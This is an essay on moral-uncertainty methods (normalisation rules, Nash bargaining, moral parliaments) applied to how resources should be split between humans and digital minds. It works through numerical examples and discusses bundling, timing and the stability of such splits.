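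A reader of Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed making one dollar equally valuable on every theory, so that distant hypothetical options wouldn't matter. In the base case, we could treat a small transfer of resources from their current owners as equally important on both views. But at p = 50%, this always recommends keeping the current split, whether humans start with 50% or 1%. The reader also worried that, on theories where money hardly matters, the proposal would greatly inflate the value of everything else.

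### Linear views and the return of all or nothing

Normalisation leads to compromise in the base case only because human-centred value levels off. If both views are linear, their values are mirror images, so range, variance, median deviation and mean difference all give them equal weight, whatever the options are. Humans then get everything at p = 51% and nothing at p = 49%, and at exactly 50% every split is equally good. Nash bargaining starting from each view's worst split would instead give humans a share of h = p.

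Max-mean and mean-min also give all-or-nothing results for linear views, but the threshold can change with how the options are spread. If they are spread evenly over log h, the average option gives humans only about 5% of resources. That is close to the best outcome on the impartial view and far from the best on the human-centred view, so under max-mean humans get everything only if p is above about 95%.

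The difference from Nash bargaining is clearer with three views. Suppose you have 30% credence in the saturating human-centred view, 20% in the linear human-centred view and 50% in the impartial view. Nash bargaining gives humans 28.6% of the resources, but the range rule gives them 0.33%. Under the range rule, the linear human-centred view and the impartial view assign equal and opposite values to every change in h, so 20 points of credence on each side cancel out. That leaves 30% in the saturating view and 30% in the impartial view, which gives the same split as if these were the only two views and had equal credence.

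If the impartial view has 50% credence, the range rule gives humans 0.33% however we divide the other 50%, as long as the saturating view gets some of it. Someone who is unsure how much the number of humans matters might welcome this stability, which Nash bargaining lacks.

But the stability disappears when the two linear views are almost equally credible. Suppose the saturating view has 10% credence, the linear human-centred view has 44% and the impartial view has 46%. Humans get 0.74% under the range rule. If one percentage point moves from the impartial view to the linear human-centred view, the two linear views have 45% each and cancel exactly. Only the saturating view's slight preference for more remains, so humans get everything.

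### Normalising one choice or all choices

So far, the options have all been ways of settling the human share, so the theories have been rescaled for that decision alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this narrow normalisation. Broad normalisation sets one scale for all the decisions a person might face.

Narrow rules all make the same recommendation when there are only two options. They give every theory the same gap between its preferred option and the other, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this to construct a cycle. A decision-maker has 40% credence in a theory that ranks C above B and B above A, 30% in one that ranks A above C and C above B, and 30% in one that ranks B above A and A above C. Choosing between two options at a time, she picks B over A with 70% of her credence behind it, C over B with 70%, and A over C with 60%.

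Views about the human share can produce the same pattern if some of them have two peaks, like the view that humans should have everything or else die out with dignity. The base case has no cycles, but the narrow range rule is still inconsistent there. At p = 51%, it chooses a human share of 0.34% when every share is available, but 100% when the only options are 0.34% and 100%.

The other problem with narrow rules is that they make every decision equally important on every theory. Whether to tell a small lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. A narrow rule can't represent this difference, so, like Nash bargaining, it gives full weight to a theory on which the human share hardly matters.

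Broad normalisation avoids both problems. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a version that averages the spread over all the sets of options the decision-maker might face, weighting each set by her prior probability of facing it, which is the probability she would assign before seeing any evidence. If the weights were her current probabilities instead, the scale would change as she learned and made decisions. She could then choose an option knowing that she would afterwards wish she had chosen another.

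Hardly anyone could calculate such an average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing which choice is correct, and that how to find it in practice is a separate question. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who needs a number for h.

A rough example shows how much the broad version could change the result. Suppose that, on the human-centred view, a typical decision is a thousandth as important as dividing all resources, and that on the impartial view it is a millionth as important. Suppose also that the decision-maker thought she was so unlikely ever to divide all resources that this decision would not affect the averages. Then w is 1/1,000, and at p = 50% humans get 0.0094%. If the two fractions differed by a factor of more than about 90,000, humans would get nothing. Broad normalisation takes account of stakes by letting some decisions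 matter more on one theory than on another, but it also lets the impartial view override the human-centred view in a one-off decision whose stakes are enormous on the impartial view.

Broad normalisation also doesn't fully solve the problem of terrible options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that it fixes the grant-maker's case, since one more rat proposal doesn't change the set of all possible options. But the result could still depend on whether that set includes options nobody would choose.

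### What no normalisation rule can do

Armstrong worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but he is less convinced by variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he says they found no rule that was clearly better than the others in every way. He finds max-mean the most appealing, but thinks the range rule has the best formal properties. Max-mean equalises how much each theory could gain from good decisions, because the mean is what you would get by acting at random and the maximum is what you would get by acting perfectly.

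Variance normalisation lacks one of these properties, that duplicating an option makes no difference. If we list policy (A) twice among the three policies, the human share at p = 50% rises from 0.34% to 0.36%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can avoid this by assigning probabilities to options, because two descriptions of the same option would then share its probability.

Armstrong's more serious worry is that, with variance, details everyone agrees are irrelevant can change how much weight each theory gets. Suppose you will learn the colour of the ink in a proposal before deciding, and no theory gives the colour any importance. You could still adopt a policy of deciding one way for blue ink and another way for black. Adding these mixed policies reduces the variance, because good and bad decisions partly average out, but it doesn't change the value of the best, worst or average policy. If the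 ink colour affects every decision equally, every theory's variance shrinks by the same proportion and their relative weights stay the same. If it affects only some decisions, theories on which those decisions matter most gain weight.

Armstrong also states, without proof, that no method that gives efficient results and doesn't simply follow one theory can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, Nash's condition that removing a losing option never changes the choice. Nash's solution seems to be an exception, but only if the disagreement point doesn't depend on which options are available.

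In *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, Armstrong adds that independence conflicts with symmetry, the requirement that the labels of options make no difference. The two conflict when three equally credible theories form a Condorcet cycle, because whichever option we choose, another should beat it if we remove the third.

One commenter on that post found independence more compelling than symmetry. They thought nobody should be able to rig the outcome by adding impossible options that are extremely good or bad on one theory and nearly neutral on another. The mass-suffering option has this effect in the base case. The commenter also considers a possible reply, that we may have to fix the scale before we know which options are possible.

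Armstrong's other impossibility claim is that none of these methods can rule out cases where a theory would do better if we replaced its values with different ones. For example, in the base case at p = 51%, the range rule gives humans 0.34% of the resources, but it would give them everything if the human-centred side claimed to have a linear view. This would matter a lot if humans and digital minds had to report their own values to an institution that divided resources this way. It isn't a problem for one person's moral uncertainty, because a theory isn't an agent that can misreport its values.

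### Should a thermostat have equal say?

Shulman and Bostrom consider using equal say to compare the preferences of different minds. Rescaling a mind's preferences doesn't change its choices, so a digital mind's choices alone can't show that its preferences are stronger than ours, let alone strong enough to make it a super-beneficiary. Giving every mind equal say mostly prevents any of them from gaining influence just by having enormously strong preferences.

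They object that equal say also ignores what kind of mind has the preferences, so a digital thermostat that "prefers" 20 degrees could get the same weight as a person. It also leaves out the emotions we normally use to judge how much somebody wants something. Powerful parties might refuse to cooperate on these terms, because they would get no more weight than parties with no power and no alternatives.

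The thermostat objection is much weaker when we give equal say to moral theories. Each theory's weight depends on our credence in it, and thermostats don't have a theory of their own. How much a thermostat's preferences matter depends on the impartial view. If they count for nothing there, normalising the view doesn't give them any weight.

The objection is much stronger for a division between real parties. Suppose eight billion humans, all with base-case preferences, share the world with eight trillion simple devices programmed to want as many resources as possible for digital systems. If the range rule gives each of them equal say, humans get 0.0094% of resources, and anyone who makes another eight trillion devices can reduce that share further. Giving the devices less weight because their minds are simpler would require an account of how much different minds matter, and people choosing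 between a human-centred and an impartial morality may not agree on one.

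## Deciding which choices are settled together and when

Like normalisation, the other methods can cover one choice at a time or many together. Someone has to decide which choices to group together before calculating h, and under some methods changing the grouping affects h more than changing p does.

### Two choices, bargained separately or together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, on which killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. She has 50% credence in a common-sense theory on which killing is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better.

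| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies Nash bargaining to each choice separately, she tosses one coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide where the money goes. Her expected value is 0 on both theories, and there is a one in four chance that she kills someone and helps the homeless, which is worth −9 on both. If she bargains over both choices at once, she lets two people die and reduces extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories.

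Separate bargains miss this compromise because neither takes into account how much one choice matters compared with the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash approach. The only non-arbitrary option is to settle all of a person's choices together, which nobody can do in practice. They therefore think a usable method should give much the same answer across a wide range of smaller groupings.

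Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer whether choices are decided together or apart, if the theories agree that the issues are separable, meaning that the value of each choice doesn't depend on the other. On the scale in the table, letting two die and reducing extinction risk each win by 19 to 1, whether Jenny decides them together or apart. Normalising the theories separately for each choice would lose this advantage, because both choices would then be ties.

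### Dividing the stock in instalments

The same problem can arise with no second issue at all, if people divide the resources in stages. Suppose p = 50% in the base case. Each Nash bargain covers one instalment, starts from the worst split of that instalment on each view, and takes earlier instalments as settled. As an illustration, humans end up with these shares of the whole stock:

| Instalments | Human share |
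| --- | --- |
| One | 0.33% |
| Two halves | 3.4% |
| Ten tenths | 33% |

After the first half is divided, humans already have 99.5% of the human-centred maximum. Little is still at stake for them, but the formula ignores scale, so it gives the remaining 0.5% as much weight as the first 99.5%. Humans therefore get 0.47% of the first half and 6.4% of the second. With more and smaller instalments, their share approaches p, which is what proportional division would give them.

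Reapplying the range rule to each instalment gives the same shares as Nash bargaining at p = 50%. On a shared scale of welfare, dividing the stock in stages makes no difference. If the impartial value of giving everything to digital minds (V) is 1,000, humans get 0.014% of all resources from the first instalment and nothing from later ones.

This matters in practice because institutions won't divide the accessible universe all at once. If they allocate the solar system this century and other galaxies later, with a new Nash bargain each time, humans could get a hundred times as much as they would from a single bargain, without anyone deciding that they should.

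### Narrow votes and the vote on everything

Voting on issues separately can leave every group in a moral parliament worse off than voting on them as a package. Suppose there are three equal groups, and each proposes a project that it values at 5 and the other two groups each value at −2. One group wants a permanent reserve for living humans, another wants equal legal rights for digital minds, and the third wants more computers. If the parliament votes on each project separately, each loses by two votes to one. Passing all three would make every group better off by 1.

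Newberry and Ord call such a sequence of decisions dominated, because another available sequence is better according to every theory. Bundling decisions reduces the problem. A single vote on everything would remove it, but they consider such a vote too complicated to be of much use.

Newberry and Ord suggest relying on common sense, and convening the parliament for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. The choice of human share certainly has such stakes, but its options are less well defined because a share's value depends on what people may do with it.

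A small bundle can capture much of the benefit. Plant describes two friends, one of whom will eat only at vegan restaurants while the other doesn't much mind. Without negotiating anything else in their friendship, they can agree to always eat vegan food and let the second friend choose the bar when they go out for drinks.

### Trading the share against safeguards

Safeguards against digital suffering are a natural issue to settle together with the human share. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a consensus policy should include measures that make it harder to produce extremely bad lives efficiently, even if those measures leave humans somewhat worse off. Humanity can thrive without such lives, and many moral views treat preventing them as extremely important.

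Suppose the safeguards are inspections of all large computers, including those that humans own. On the human-centred view, the loss of privacy costs 0.2 percentage points of the maximum. On the impartial view, going without inspections costs 20 points, because some owners would run suffering minds. At p = 50%, the base case gives these illustrative results under Nash bargaining, with expected values where there is a coin toss:

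| How the delegates decide | Human share | Inspections | Human-centred value | Impartial value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separately | 0.33% | Coin toss | 99.57% | 89.7% |
| Together, with the separate results as the fallback | 2.2% | Yes | 99.75% | 97.8% |
| Together, starting from the worst efficient outcomes | 0.36% | Yes | 99.50% | 99.6% |

In the second row, the human-centred delegates give up an even chance of avoiding inspections, worth 0.1 points to them. The impartial delegates give up nearly 2% of all resources and get guaranteed safeguards instead of an even chance of them. Both sides gain, and the human share is almost seven times as large as before.

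It rises so much because the human-centred view's score is already close to its maximum, so even a small compensation takes a lot of resources. If inspections lowered that score by more than about 0.66 points, no human share would be large enough to make up for the loss. The impartial delegates would have to offer something else, such as limits on who may see the results.

Bundling doesn't always benefit both sides. In the third row, it leaves the human-centred view slightly worse off than separate decisions would. Only the method in the second row rules this out, because it uses the separate results as its disagreement point. People who would settle the two issues separately if talks failed therefore have a good reason to use those results as the disagreement point too. A single unsure person has less reason to, since the separate results depend on where she drew the first boundary.

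### Bargaining before the facts are known

Deciding which choices to settle together also means deciding when the delegates bargain. In an argument by Wei Dai, restated in the essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, delegates bargain before they know how many resources the universe contains. Total utilitarians care far more about having influence in a huge universe than in a small one, so they should trade influence in small universes for influence in large ones. If our universe turns out to be small, it might be rational to behave as if they had made that deal, though the essay adds that a total utilitarian may not accept this.

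To see how this could affect the human share, suppose the universe contains either 1 unit of resources or 1,000, with equal probability, and p = 50%. The human-centred view follows the base-case curve for the first unit and hardly values anything beyond it. These illustrative figures show the human share for each size of universe:

| Method | Small universe, decided after | Small universe, decided before | Large universe, decided after | Large universe, decided before |
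| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional division, with trades chosen by Nash's formula | 50% | 100% | 50% | 2.2% |
| Nash bargaining from the worst splits | 0.33% | 7.5% | 0.011% | 0.0075% |

In the first row, each side begins with half of whatever exists. Dividing one uniform resource normally leaves nothing to trade, but uncertainty about its size makes a trade possible. The impartial delegates give up half a unit if the universe is small and get about 478 more units if it is large. The human-centred delegates also gain, but by less than 0.001 percentage points, because they were already nearly satisfied.

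If the universe turns out to be small, digital minds get nothing under the deal, even though the decision-maker still has 50% credence in the impartial view. Should she hold the impartial delegates to the deal?

The argument for honouring the deal is that both sides preferred it before they knew how large the universe was. Insurance similarly depends on the policy still holding after people learn whether their houses have burned down. But policyholders sign a contract, and the insurer pays those whose houses burn. Dai's delegates may never have met, and the large universe in which the impartial side would have gained doesn't exist.

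She could instead honour only the deals that the delegates would have made with the evidence she has now. Knowing that the universe is small, they would have had nothing to trade, so digital minds would get half. But this rule also prevents genuine gains. With 478 extra units at stake against half a unit, the impartial delegates would have been eager to commit to a binding deal.

The second rule seems better for one person's moral uncertainty. It's hard to see why imaginary deals based on a mistake about cosmology should cancel a moral view she still finds as plausible as its rival. The case is different when two real groups sign a contract about facts neither knows, such as how efficient digital minds will be, because the losing side accepted the risk and would have kept the winnings.

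Maximising expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale avoids the question. It values each possible universe separately and then adds up the results, so the best share for a small universe is the same before and after anyone learns the universe's size.

### Reopening the split

People can learn about morality as well as facts. Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should meet and when it should repeal its earlier decisions. Suppose p is 50% today, and further moral inquiry will move it to either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. A permanent split stays based on 50%, while a split that can be reopened follows the new credence. The consequences of this difference depend on the method.

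Kaczmarek and colleagues make shares proportional to credence, so reopening changes the human share from 50% to 10% or 90%. The average is still 50%, but an owner who might lose galaxies at the next review has a reason to use them up before then, and using them in a hurry makes them worth less to everyone.

Majority voting between two views is even less stable, because humans gain or lose everything each time p crosses 50%. Delegates who expect this could agree to a permanent compromise while the seats are evenly divided and neither side knows who will benefit from the next change.

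With Nash bargaining from the worst splits, the human share in the base case moves from 0.33% to 0.11% or 0.99%, but only if the new talks start afresh. If they use the existing share as the fallback, it never changes, because any other share is worse on one of the views. A rule that protects the status quo therefore makes the split permanent, even if the constitution allows it to be reopened.

On a shared scale with V = 1,000, humans have 0.014% now and would have 0.010% or 0.032% later. The difference between a permanent and a revisable share is small here. It matters much more when V is so large that humans get nothing, because if humanity dies out, there may be nobody to benefit from a change of mind.

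Suppose V is ten million, and inquiry will establish for certain which view is right, with even odds on each. Keeping 0.01% of resources for humans until then preserves a 50% chance of an all-human world, which has a value of 1. If value accumulates evenly over time, the expected loss is 500 times the fraction of the available time that inquiry takes. The reserve is worthwhile if inquiry takes less than a thousandth of that time. For a civilisation that could last a billion years, inquiry could take almost a million years.

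So the same method that would give humans nothing in a permanent split can favour keeping them alive while people are still learning. This calculation assumes that digital minds would hand over everything if the human-centred view won, which may be neither possible nor right once those minds exist.

### When digital minds outnumber humans

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish whether a compromise is attractive in advance from whether it holds up afterwards. It is fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well, but Shulman and Bostrom think the greater challenge is achieving an arrangement that "stably avoids one party trampling the other".

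One practical challenge is that institutions would have to protect humans indefinitely, even when digital minds are more numerous, faster and highly capable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have good lives, want to preserve the arrangement, and would design their successors to want the same.

The size of the human share affects how stable it is. If humans have 0.01% of all resources, digital minds could increase their own by only about 0.01% by seizing that share, so a conflict that destroyed 0.1% of the total would leave them worse off. If humans have 50%, digital minds could double what they have by seizing it. But humans with 0.01% would have very little to defend themselves with, so they would depend on digital minds continuing to think that seizing it isn't worthwhile.

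A policy that looked fair beforehand might also require morally unacceptable treatment later. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would endorse the same measures for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. They mention a principle that two beings with the same functioning and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence differently. Someone who accepts this can't give digital minds a smaller share merely because a company manufactured them.

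Some restrictions pass this test. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would then probably limit reproduction, for example by requiring parents to post a bond that covers each child's needs. If people could copy themselves, anyone who did so might have to share their vote with their copies.

The last rule would also protect a split that depends on votes. In the assembly where sixty members hold the human-centred view and forty hold the impartial one, the human-centred share of the vote falls from 60% to 13% if each of the forty makes nine copies who agree with her. If copies share their creator's vote, it stays at 60%.

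Shulman and Bostrom are less sure about engineering digital minds to support human privileges. They think the minds' endorsement would strengthen the case for those privileges, but ask whether it is objectionable to design someone's preferences so that they will consent. They suggest considering how we would react to a proposal to shape human children this way. Consent seems weak evidence that the split is fair if the minds were designed to give it.

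Creating digital minds can also change the weights without any new moral argument. Suppose a 60% credence in putting humans first includes 20 points from the view that we have duties only to those who already exist. Once digital minds exist, this view no longer favours humans. The human share would then fall from 60% to 40% under proportional division, and from 100% to zero under a majority vote. Because this change is foreseeable, the parties to an earlier compromise should specify whether it counts as a reason to reopen the agreement.

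### Fixing the boundary before calculating

Someone who wants to calculate h could settle these points first:

1. Define the whole stock, and divide it in one decision even if people will receive it in stages.
2. List the other issues that at least one view would trade for a different share. Bundle the few with the highest stakes, and say what will happen to the rest.
3. Choose what happens if there is no deal, before seeing which starting point gives the most appealing share.
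4. Write down which facts are still unknown, and whether deals that depend on them will remain binding once the facts are known.
5. Specify what can reopen the split, who can reopen it, and whether the old share is the new starting point. Until inquiry has gone much further, avoid any share that nobody could reverse.
6. Imagine the arrangement after digital minds outnumber humans. If it would collapse, or if we wouldn't accept it between groups of humans, change the options.
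7. Calculate h with this boundary, then with a slightly wider and a slightly narrower one. If the three results differ greatly, return to the second step before arguing about p.
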